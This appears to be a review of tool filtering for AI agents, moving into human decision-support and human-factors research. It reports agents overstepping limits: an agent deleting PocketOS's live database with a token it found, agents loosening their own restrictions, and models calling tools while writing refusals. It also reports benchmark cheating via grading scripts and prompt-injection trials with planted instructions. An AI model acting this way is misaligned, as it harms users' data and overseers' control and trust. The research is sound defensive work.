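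Training aimed at the choice of tool worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool use, then let them practise. Models received a reward of 1 for completing a task with narrow tools, 0.3 for calling a broad tool after trying all the narrow ones, and −1 for calling a broad tool earlier. Qwen3-8B's rate of needless broad calls fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool choice fell by at most 3.3 points in the three models they trained.

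The practice scenarios followed the same pattern as the test, with narrow tools that fail once and then work. The models may therefore have learned more about retrying in that situation than about judging how much access a task needs.

Neither study tested a filter. In ToolPrivBench, a narrow tool is always enough, so removing the broad tools would eliminate the problem and every task could still be done. A developer with a real registry can't be sure that a narrow tool will always be enough, and an agent without a broad tool might give up after the errors, as Claude often did.

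### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A filter can instead hold back a hazardous tool until the task requires it and the system has evidence that its use is allowed. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, extended their causal filter, which finds the shortest sequence of tools to a goal, in this way. Their Risk-Aware Causal Gating works in four steps:

1. Developers label every tool as low, medium or high risk. Low-risk tools only read or check things. Medium-risk tools make changes that are easy to reverse, while high-risk ones do something irreversible, affect outsiders or move money. A doubtful tool gets the higher label.
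2. Each medium- or high-risk tool has an authorization condition, a fact that the system must establish before showing the tool. For example, `send_email` needs a confirmed recipient. Only a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, can establish the fact, and text inside an email cannot.
3. The filter searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score, which depends on length and risk.
4. It shows the next tool in that sequence if the authorization condition holds. Otherwise it shows a tool that can establish the missing fact. If there is none, it shows no risky tool and asks for help from outside.

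If a user asks for a summary of an email, sending a message isn't part of the sequence, so `send_email` never appears. If the user asks for a reply, `send_email` appears only after the system has confirmed the recipient.

The path score is

score = number of tools + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk one adds 1 and a high-risk one adds 4. The developer sets λ (lambda), the penalty for risk. Suppose one high-risk tool could reach the goal in a single step, while a safe path needs four low-risk tools. The short path scores 1 + 4λ and the safe one scores 4, so they tie when

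λ = (4 − 1) / 4 = 3/4

With λ at 0.5, the short path scores 3 and the filter chooses it. With λ at 1, the short path scores 5, so the filter chooses the safe path, even though the safe path is three steps longer.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the filter on the 102 tasks from their earlier experiment and on 80 new tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent was allowed to use it. They also ran 240 trials per method in which an email or file contained an instruction to make a harmful call.

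| What the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Injected harmful calls made | Tasks completed | Authorization tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Top ten by keyword | 2.66 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tools whose preconditions are met | 1.51 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Next tool on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Risk-aware gate, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% | 50% |
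| Risk-aware gate, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Keyword filtering hid about 90% of the risky tools but prevented none of the injected calls. An attacker needs only one suitable tool, and a filter based on relevance tends to keep the risky tools that resemble the request. The number of risky tools on a list is therefore a poor measure of safety.

### What the gate's zero means

The agent in this table was a simple program, not a language model, and it followed every planted instruction if the right tool was visible. The column for injected calls therefore measures only whether the tool was visible at that moment. The gate's 0% follows from its design, because no agent can call an absent tool if the software rejects such calls, however persuasive the instruction.

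The other rates depend on the tasks that Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote. The ordinary causal filter let through 25% of the injected calls because 20 of the 80 new tasks contained a risky shortcut.

No injected call got through at any penalty (λ) tested, so the authorization condition provides the protection. The penalty determines whether the agent finds a permitted route, so task completion is the useful measurement. With λ at 2, the agent completed every task. With λ at 0.5, the planner chose the risky shortcut, the gate withheld the tool, and the task stopped.

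Even so, the completion rates are weak evidence of how language models would perform. The program completed every task when given the ten tools ranked highest by keyword, whereas real models had completed only 72% of the 102 older tasks with the same kind of list.

Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated part of the test with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Nova Pro. Every model made harmful calls in exactly 25% of trials with the ordinary causal filter and 0% with the gate. The results were probably identical because the set-up forced models to choose a visible tool where the service allowed it, so a model that saw only the risky tool couldn't refuse. The test confirms that the gate works with real models, but it doesn't show how often they would follow a planted instruction if they had a choice. The gate also used about 17% more tokens than the causal filter because it sometimes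 added a confirmation step.

The gate's protection rests on three assumptions:

- **The software enforces the list.** Some models call tools that they can't see, so merely hiding a tool isn't enough.
- **The labels and conditions are correct.** Two people labelled the test's 100 tools. A wrong label in a registry of thousands could expose a dangerous tool, and separate labels miss harm that comes from combining tools, such as reading a private file and then posting its contents.
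- **The authorization is trustworthy.** When the researchers let planted text set the authorization fact, the rate of injected calls rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with the ordinary causal filter.

Some of the test's authorizations are weak. For example, reading an email meets the condition for deleting it, although people want to keep many of the emails they read. In such cases, `delete_email` stays hidden only if the filter correctly determines that the user's goal doesn't involve deleting anything.

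The gate also offers no protection once it has shown a tool. An agent with an authorized payment tool can still pay the wrong amount.

### Measuring over-blocking

A filter that withholds every tool would also score zero on injected calls, so Iyer and Suresh Babu report two measures of over-blocking: the share of steps at which the next tool in a reference solution was visible, and the share of tasks needing authorization that failed because the filter never showed a legitimate tool.

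The two measures can differ considerably. The keyword filter showed the reference tool at only 82% of steps but blocked no tasks by the second measure, presumably because the agent found other ways to complete them.

The overall failure rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With λ at 0.5, the gate blocked half of the tasks that needed authorization, but only 11% of all tasks failed. Because most requests never need a hazardous tool, a developer who looked only at the overall failure rate could miss a serious problem with cancellations or payments.

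*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Delays and user burden matter because a filter can avoid blocking a task by asking the user to confirm every step. Such a filter would score perfectly on Iyer and Suresh Babu's measures, but few people would tolerate it for long.

### A web tool and harmful requests

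In ToolPrivBench and the injection trials, the user wants something legitimate. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tests harmful requests. In their October experiment, the researchers gave each of seven small open models one tool, which fetched a web page's text. They paired 296 harmful requests with relevant pages and gave the model each page's address. For comparison, they also asked the model for a harmless summary of the same page.

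The last two columns show the share of all harmful requests that ended in a harmful answer, with and without a tool call.

| Model | Tool calls, harmful request | Tool calls, harmless request | Harmful answer after a call | Harmful answer without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 100% | 78.0% | 0.7% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 99.7% | 64.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 100% | 42.2% | 0% |
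| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.3% | 54.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 100% | 32.8% | 0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 100% | 30.4% | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 95.3% | 7.8% | 59.5% |

All seven models called the tool less often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, but most still called it for more than half of the harmful requests. Three commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, called it for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones.

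Counting tool calls can be misleading. Mistral 7B, for example, rarely fetched the page but often gave a harmful answer from its training data. Removing a web tool can't prevent such answers, but removing a payment tool can prevent payments, because a model can't send money through text alone.

The table also can't show how much harm the tool itself caused, because models chose when to call it and may have done so mostly for requests they were willing to help with anyway. A fair test would compare answers to the same requests with and without the tool.

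The purpose of a request affected whether the agent called the tool more than its topic did. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one changed the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with eight for replacing the topic. A filter that withheld the tool whenever a dangerous topic came up would therefore block many people with legitimate reasons to read about it.

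Warnings helped only a little. The researchers tried a safety warning, a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, and both together. These lowered the rate of tool calls for harmful requests by an average of 14.2 percentage points in six models. With both, models still called the tool for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

About a third (33.6%) of the tool calls made in response to harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same reply. The tool in this test only read a page, so the calls did no damage. If a model did the same with a tool that sends or deletes things, a user who read only the text could believe nothing had happened. A monitor therefore has to check the calls as well as the text.

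Training models to refuse in writing reduced harmful calls by 20 to 62 points in three models, and those models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. But it made Granite and Mistral 7B stop using the tool for harmless requests too.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details.

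According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, an AI agent tried to fix a problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an access token (a kind of password for software) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, which were on the same volume.

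Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that customers lost reservations and that some had no records for people arriving to collect their cars. Techzine says the company could not fully recover several months of data, but Financial Express reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Most of the details come from Crane. The agent wrote that it had guessed, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

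The agent did not need to delete anything. As in ToolPrivBench, it chose a more powerful option after a minor failure. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands, but nothing enforced the rule.

Removing a `delete_volume` tool from the agent's list would probably not have helped, because the agent could send its own request to Railway with the token it had found. A token limited to web addresses would have stopped the deletion, and a separate backup would have made it far less serious.

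### When one tool can do almost anything

Coding agents usually have a shell (command line), which runs whatever commands the agent writes. It is only one tool on the list, but it can delete files, install programs and send data over the internet. Critics of tool filtering can fairly object that hiding `delete_file` achieves little if the agent can delete the same file with a shell command.

Developers also have good reason to keep the shell. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two sets of office tasks. Some agents had only specialised tools, some had only a shell, and others could write short programs that were limited to the specialised tools.

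| Tasks and model | Specialised tools | Shell only | Programs limited to those tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% | 52.9% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 45.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% | 40.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 44.6% | 37.8% |

The shell scored higher in every comparison and used fewer tokens than the specialised tools. Part of its advantage on TheAgentCompany may come from reaching things that the 60 specialised tools, which the researchers wrote themselves, did not cover.

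The shell also let agents cheat. During development, some found the answers in the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read files belonging to simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. Mak and colleagues let the agents keep the shell but blocked the website and encrypted the files.

Defenders of least privilege recommend the same approach more generally. Mak and colleagues favour a shell when developers can isolate the code it runs, and a fixed list of tools when security rules require one. Isolation also has to limit what else the agent can access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell for its work but also has stored passwords, access to internal services and permission to change shared files. The developer could remove much of that extra access without removing the shell.

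Blocking individual commands is less reliable. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), a study of shared computing clusters, points out that an agent can get the same effect through a script or another program. It also reports that agents retried commands with administrator rights and loosened their own restrictions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found a similar problem with protecting individual tools. The file protections in coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic applied to particular tools, and the shell bypassed them.

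*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes basing permissions on the task, so that an agent fixing a failed test can't change the system that releases the software. A separate service would give the agent a short-lived credential for each operation, which could have left no powerful token for the agent at PocketOS to find. But the paper notes that nobody has tested the existing designs for separating and checking an agent's actions in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands.

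A fixed list of specialised tools is easier to inspect than a shell, and it may cover much of the same work. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), 97.3% of a shell agent's calls on the business platform ServiceNow were web requests to that service. A much narrower tool could presumably have made most of these requests.

In 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent without a shell needed data that none of its tools exposed. It created a script on the platform and ran it on the server to get the data. A developer who removes the shell therefore has to look for other tools that can run code, whatever their names.

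## Human experiments in which software narrows the choices

A filter can be a rule the chooser must obey or advice the chooser may ignore. Experiments on AI agents rarely compare the two, but decision-support researchers have done so with people. Software shortens a list of possible answers or moves, a person picks from what is left, and the researchers compare the result with what people do unaided.

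### From simulated experts to real people

Most decision-support software suggests one answer and leaves the person to decide when to trust it, which people often misjudge. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes removing that decision by making the expert choose from a shortlist. A classifier, a program that assigns labels, scores every possible label, and a conformal threshold turns the scores into the shortlist, called a prediction set. A larger set is more likely to include the right answer but makes the choice harder. The method therefore searches for the coverage (how often the set includes the right answer) at which the expert gets the most answers right, rather than fixing it in advance.

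The test used photographs that people had already labelled on their own, with 94.7% accuracy. The best of three classifiers scored 96.4%. The researchers predicted that experts would reach 99.0% with that classifier's prediction sets, compared with 98.0% with the best shortlist of fixed length. They did not show any expert a shortlist, but used the softmax rule to predict how people would choose from one. That rule builds in some of the gain, because it assumes that part of every removed option's share goes to the right answer.

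They also tried the harsher assumption that when a wrong label is removed, everyone who would have picked it picks another wrong one. The simulated experts still did better, because an accurate classifier often produces a set that contains only the right label.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), a follow-up with real people, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants. Participants had to say which of 16 things, such as a bear, a knife or a truck, appeared in a distorted photograph. They were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

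The study compared two versions of the same shortlist of labels. In the strict version, people could choose only from the shortlist. The lenient version added an "Other" button that let them choose any other label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive width.

This is surprising, because only the lenient version lets a person give the right answer when the software has dropped it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people did this, but less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. That comparison somewhat overstates the case for strictness, because it includes wrong answers chosen from within the set, which the strict version would also have allowed. The overall accuracy figures don't have this problem.

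The participants were members of the public and the labels were everyday words, so a person who didn't see "truck" on the list would still know that trucks exist. An agent usually has no information about a tool whose definition it has never been shown, so an "Other" button would mean something different to it.

### Variable and fixed shortlists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether a shortlist should vary in length. They pre-registered a trial with 450 people, 50 in each of nine groups. Each person did one of three tasks with no help, with the classifier's top three labels, or with a conformal set, whose length varied. The researchers matched the two kinds of shortlist for coverage, so neither had the advantage of including the right answer more often. People could still choose labels outside the shortlist.

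The last two columns give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, in standard deviations of individual scores.

| Task | Average conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photo | 1.7 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 2.5 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Say what kind of thing a name refers to | 1.8 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 |

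All six gains were statistically significant. The team departed from its plan by replacing a dataset that turned out to contain many non-English sentences and by using a simpler statistical test. Neither change looks likely to explain the results.

Conformal sets were shorter than three labels on average, and their length also indicated how sure the classifier was. The trial can't separate these two advantages. In a follow-up on the emotion task, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the conformal sets were slightly longer (2.8 labels instead of 2.5), close to the 55.4% that people reached with three fixed labels. For sets of the same length, accuracy was about the same in both versions, but the version with longer sets had fewer single-label sets, on which people did best. Much of the benefit may therefore come from cases in which the software leaves only one label.

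Shortlists didn't reliably save time. Conformal sets clearly sped people up only on the task about names.

Even with the advice, people were less accurate than the classifier on the emotion task and the task about names. They would have done better on both by always accepting its top answer, which was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task. On the photo task, people were more accurate than the classifier even without help.

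On the emotion task, the researchers told people that the set had a 92% chance of containing the right answer, and people chose from it 92% of the time. That rate is right only if people chose outside the set when it lacked the answer. If they had chosen outside it at random, the set would have contained the answer in 92% of those cases. This may partly explain why a strict version can do better.

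### The wildfire game

An agent's early choices change what it faces later, whereas naming a picture is a single decision. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested shortlists in a game with a series of decisions. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step the player puts out one burning tile by clicking it, and then the fire spreads at random, more easily where the trees are dense. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends. In all, 1,600 people played ten games each.

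The researchers first trained an AI on 150,000 simulated games to estimate how well the rest of the game would go after each possible click. The software rescales these estimates so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The best tile is always available, and any other tile stays available if

score + W ≥ 1 − ε

The width parameter ε runs from 0 to 1, and W is a small random boost, typically about 0.01. The software fades the remaining burning tiles and ignores clicks on them, so the restriction is strict.

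Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.80 and 0. Without the boost, an ε of 0.1 keeps two tiles, 0.25 keeps three, and 1 keeps all four. The same ε leaves the player more tiles to choose from when the AI scores several almost equally, and fewer when one scores far above the rest.

At the best width, around 0.1, assisted players earned 29.65% more reward than unaided players and 2.31% more than the AI playing alone. The reward is negative, roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so these percentages are reductions in losses. For every 100 tiles unaided players lost, the AI alone would have lost about 72 and assisted players about 70. The AI alone therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided play.

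The 2.31% is also probably a little too high, because the study tried about 40 widths and the one with the best average probably benefited from some luck. Several widths did beat both parties, and the researchers found a statistically significant difference when they pooled games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. But they picked that range from the same data, so a new set of games at one width chosen in advance would be a better test.

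### Finding the best width by trial

Testing 40 widths with 400 games each is wasteful if most of the widths are clearly bad. A bandit algorithm runs more trials on the options that are doing well. In the wildfire study, each width is an option and each game is a trial.

The algorithm relies on neighbouring widths giving similar results. This is what the random boost is for. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add a tile to the list in every similar situation. With it, the tile's chance of appearing rises smoothly. The search then works like this:

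1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and play a few games at the midpoint of each.
2. Drop any interval whose average reward falls too far below the best one.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and play more games at each new midpoint. In the study's version, the number of games per midpoint goes from 4 to 16 to 64 and so on.
4. Apply a stricter cut-off each round, and stop when the budget of games runs out.

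Straitouri and colleagues tested this method on results they had already collected. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best width than a method that divided its games evenly among 100 widths. The evidence for the method comes from this replay, because the accompanying proof gives no guarantee at the setting used in the study, where its upper limit on the chance of failure is above 100%.

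When ε is near 0, the AI effectively decides, and when ε is 1, the player chooses freely. The best ε therefore gives results at least as good on average as the AI or the player alone, provided that the search finds it.

The picture study used a faster search that depends on a stronger assumption. It assumes that a person who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it, and that a person who misses the right label in a set would also miss it in any larger one. One answer at a middle width then determines the result for at least half of the remaining widths. On all but the easiest pictures, people were more accurate on average with smaller sets that included the right answer. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez scrambled the answers to break this pattern for every picture, the search still chose a width that was only 3.8% less accurate than the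 best one.

### When a person and a filter beat both

People choose more accurately from a shortlist than from the full list only if the shortlist prevents more mistakes than it causes by leaving out right answers.

The other comparison is with the filter alone, taking its own top choice every time. Suppose that choice is right in 85 of 100 cases. The person wrongly overrides it in five of those 85 but finds the right answer in eight of the other 15. Together they get 88 right, three more than the filter alone. If the person corrects only three of the filter's errors, they get 83 right, and it would be better to use the filter alone.

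A person will make more corrections than mistakes only if they have information that the filter lacks. For example, a doctor may have spoken to the patient, while the software has only a photograph. Hullman and colleagues argue that when people have no extra information, full automation should give the best decisions. They cite decades of research in which statistical models outperformed human judgement on the same facts.

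The wildfire game seems to be an exception, since the player and the AI work from the same board. But the AI was an imperfect player, and people may have judged some close decisions better than it did, which would mean they knew something it had not learned. If that was their only advantage, it could also explain why they added so little.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who misuse advice from an AI, for example by overlooking how much of it repeats what they already know. When a person and the AI share a lot of information, they can do better together than either alone only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. Misused advice does more harm than good below that range, and the AI should decide alone above it. The range narrows as the overlap in information grows, and it can disappear. The model covers advice rather than strict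 shortlists, but overlap should matter for both.

An AI agent often has more information than the filter that selects its tools. The agent can use the whole conversation and the results of earlier calls, while a keyword filter only compares a request with some tool descriptions. If the same model both filters the tools and chooses among them, the two steps share much more of their information. When Suresh Babu and Iyer's causal filter showed only the next tool in a correct plan, the agent could not have improved on the filter's selection.

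### Conformal sets as decision aids

Hullman and colleagues also question whether giving people prediction sets is a good idea. A set doesn't rank its members. Someone who receives accurate probabilities can work out which action has the best expected result, but there is no single correct way to use a set. People may use it to check an answer they already had in mind, or consider only its members. They may treat all the members as equally likely, or prepare for the worst one. People can therefore make different decisions from the same set.

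A doctor whose software returns two possible diagnoses, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and psoriasis, may think psoriasis more likely and still be right to test for melanoma first, because missing melanoma would be much worse. In a study that counts only correct labels, this choice would be an error if the patient had psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues recommend finding out which strategies people actually use, and warn against concluding from any one experiment that a particular level of coverage is generally best.

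De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that conformal sets do not always make people as accurate as possible. A conformal set contains the labels the classifier scores highest, so it can't leave out a wrong label that tempts people and keep a lower-scoring one that people would not mistake for the right answer. Finding the best possible sets is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. A simple method that builds sets step by step did better than conformal prediction in simulations and came close to the best possible result.

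Strict restriction avoids one of these problems because people no longer have to decide when to choose outside the set. They still have to choose within it without knowing how the software ranked the options, since Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the ranking from their participants. A tool filter usually reveals its ranking through the order of the list, and agents may favour whatever comes first.

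### Counterfactual harm

A shortlist that raises average accuracy can still make some people get answers wrong that they would have gotten right without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. A net gain of three percentage points could mean that the shortlist fixed three answers in 100 and spoiled none, or that it fixed ten and spoiled seven.

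The same person can't answer the same question for the first time twice, so nobody can observe this harm directly. But if people never do worse with a smaller set that includes the right answer, a strict shortlist can spoil an answer only by dropping the right label. Then

harm = share of cases in which the person was right unaided and the set lacks the right label

The formula needs only answers that people gave on their own, so before anyone uses a proposed filter, a developer can run it on old cases and count the harm it would have done.

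It also lets the developer set a limit. With *n* past cases, of which the filter would have spoiled *c*, the rule is to choose a width for which

(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit

With 199 past cases and a 5% limit on average harm, the filter may cause harm in at most nine of those cases. Average harm in new cases then stays within the limit, as long as they resemble the old ones and the assumption about smaller sets holds. If that assumption holds only on average rather than for each person, the data give only lower and upper bounds on the harm, which are often far apart.

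The researchers applied this to the distorted photographs with five classifiers. Every width short of the full list did some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm, and a 1% limit on harm ruled out the most accurate width. All of these results come from one collection of pictures.

Counterfactual harm counts only the cases where the filter removes the right answer and the person would have chosen it without the filter, so it can be much lower than the filter's miss rate. If a filter drops the right answer in 10% of cases, the harm is 2% when people would have got four-fifths of those cases wrong anyway, but nearly 10% when they would have got almost all of them right.

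### Using these methods on AI agents

Much of this applies to agents. A developer can put an adjustable cut-off on a filter's relevance scores, run the agent with many different cut-offs, and keep the one with which it completes the most tasks. These trials should cost less than trials with people, such as the wildfire study, which cost £5,280. But the developer needs a reliable way to tell whether each task succeeded, and the trials should run in a simulation if the longer lists include hazardous tools.

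The zooming search is a better starting point than the faster one from the picture study. The faster search assumes that agents do better with smaller sets, which may not be true, so it could settle on the wrong width. Suresh Babu and Iyer's agents, for example, did worse with about six tools than with all 100, although the short list should have included the needed one. The formula for counterfactual harm also assumes that smaller sets help, so it could miss failures that a filter causes while the needed tool is still on the list.

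Developers hardly need the formula for agents, because they can reset an agent and give it the same request with and without the filter. People can't be tested this way because they remember the picture. An agent's choices vary between runs, so each request needs several runs in each condition. The developer can then count how many tasks the filter fixed and how many it spoiled.

Repantis and colleagues gave Claude adaptive and fixed lists that differed in coverage as well as length, so it would also help to match coverage, as Cresswell and colleagues did.

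It is unclear whether strict filters work better than lenient ones when a language model is choosing the tool. A direct test would compare three groups of agents. The first would see only the shortlist, and any other call would be rejected. The second would see every tool, with the shortlist marked as recommended, and the third would see every tool with no marking. None of the agent experiments described so far makes this comparison. It would also help to record how often the filter's top-ranked tool was right, because the test could not otherwise show whether the agent and the filter together do better than either alone.

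The closest evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that blocking suspicious calls on the turn when a tool was hidden helped most of the models they tested, which favours strictness. On one of Mazhar and colleagues' benchmarks, however, agents failed every task with a fixed list of 50 tools but completed some when they could ask for more. Strictness probably helps only when the shortlist rarely leaves out what the chooser needs.

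The human studies also provide little evidence about hazardous tools. They count every wrong label as equally bad, and the worst move in the wildfire game destroys only simulated trees.

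## Human-factors research on menus, blocked functions and machine suggestions

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines. Decades before anyone built a tool filter, they were testing what happens when a machine narrows a person's choices, often with professionals such as pilots and doctors as subjects. Some of their findings plausibly have counterparts in AI agents, but few researchers have tested these parallels directly.

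### Where a filter sits on the scale of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of how much of a decision a computer takes over from a person. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1 and ignores the person at level 10. Four of the levels in between resemble ways of giving an AI agent its tools, if the agent takes the person's place and the tool filter takes the computer's.

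| Level | What the computer does | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers every option | The agent sees the whole registry |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A filter shows a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A filter shows only its top match |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A second model picks a tool, runs it and returns the result |

The same list can be at different levels depending on the rules around it. When Suresh Babu and Iyer's causal filter shows one tool, it would be at level 4 if the agents were free not to call that tool. Their agents had to call it, so the filter determined the choice.

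Level 3 also covers both strict and lenient shortlists, so a developer needs to specify both the level and whether the software enforces the list. Critics complained that the scale gives designers no basis for choosing a level, though its inventors never meant it to.

### Errors of omission and commission

People who rely on an automated aid make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the aid didn't alert them. In an error of commission, they follow the aid's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

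In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

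An agent with a filtered tool list makes an error of omission if it skips a step because the filter left out the tool, when a search would have found it. It makes an error of commission if it calls an unsuitable tool because the filter listed it. For example, if a user wants to cancel a dentist appointment but the filter hides `delete_event`, an agent that does nothing makes an error of omission, and one that moves the appointment to next year makes an error of commission.

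The students could always check the gauges, but an agent often has no other source of information about the registry. If it can't search the registry, the omission is the filter's error rather than the agent's, and the agent can only report the gap.

Some results from AI models resemble these errors. Cheng et al. and Choi et al. both found that some models continued a task when the tools it required were missing, but the cause may have been misinterpretation of the task rather than reliance on the tool list.

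Paturi and colleagues' test comes closer, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped answering questions it could answer without a tool when it was given one, an error of omission caused by the tool list itself.

### The Hick–Hyman law

Designers often justify short menus with Hick's law, which concerns reaction times. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, trace the law to experiments by the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman in the early 1950s. Hick connected ten lamps to ten telegraph keys, one for each finger. A random lamp lit up every five seconds, and the participant had to press the matching key. Hick was the only participant in the first experiment, and he had completed more than 8,000 practice trials beforehand.

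The time *T* to respond rose with the uncertainty *H* about which lamp would light:

T = a + b·H

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the task. With *n* equally likely options, *H* is log₂ *n* bits, so each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time. (Hick found that *n* + 1 fitted slightly better, because the participant also had to tell whether any lamp had lit.) At about 200 milliseconds per bit, going from four lamps to eight adds about a fifth of a second.

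If the options are not equally likely, the uncertainty is

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, but if one comes up 90% of the time they give only 0.47.

Liu and colleagues report that the law usually holds up to three or four bits, which is eight to 16 equally likely options. Practice weakens the effect. In one experiment, two months of practice reduced the response time added by each bit from 73 milliseconds to 23. When the response is obvious, such as pressing a key that vibrates under one's finger, the number of options has almost no effect on response time.

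Liu and colleagues also argue that the law is a reason not to split a long menu into short ones, though designers usually take it as a reason to do so. Under the formula, one choice among 16 options takes a + 4b, while two successive choices, each among four options, take 2a + 4b in total. Both menus require the same number of bits, but the split menu adds the fixed time *a* twice.

Each extra step adds a similar fixed overhead for agents, because the model has to run again. But a long list adds more overhead than the law would predict, because the total length of the tool definitions grows in proportion to the number of tools rather than to its logarithm.

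Reading time has no clear counterpart in a model, which doesn't scan down a list until it finds the right item, as a person does with a menu. The closest equivalent may be the reasoning that some models write before they act. The cut-off replies in Xu and colleagues' test suggest that longer lists can make models reason more, but we can't tell from a count of those replies whether the increase follows Hick's curve.

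### Choice overload

Another popular argument for short lists is that too many options put people off choosing at all. Much of its fame comes from an experiment reported in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in which a tasting table in an upscale grocery store displayed either six jams or 24. The larger display attracted more shoppers, and everyone who came to the table received a coupon for a dollar off. Among those who saw six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

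In another of their experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from six rated theirs 6.3. The group with 30 options was also less likely to take a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part (12% compared with 48%).

Later studies often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants in total. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. Across 63 comparisons, the mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. A repeat of the jam study in an upscale German supermarket also found no overload.

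The average effect was near zero, but the results varied more than chance would explain, so there could be real effects in both directions. People who knew the products well or already had clear preferences tended to do better with more options. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found more overload in published articles than in unpublished ones, and less in newer experiments than in older ones. But most of the unexplained variation disappeared when they left out the six highest and six lowest results, so a few extreme studies may account for much of it.

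Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- the options are hard to compare
- the decision itself is difficult
- people are unsure what they want
- they mainly want to make the choice with little effort

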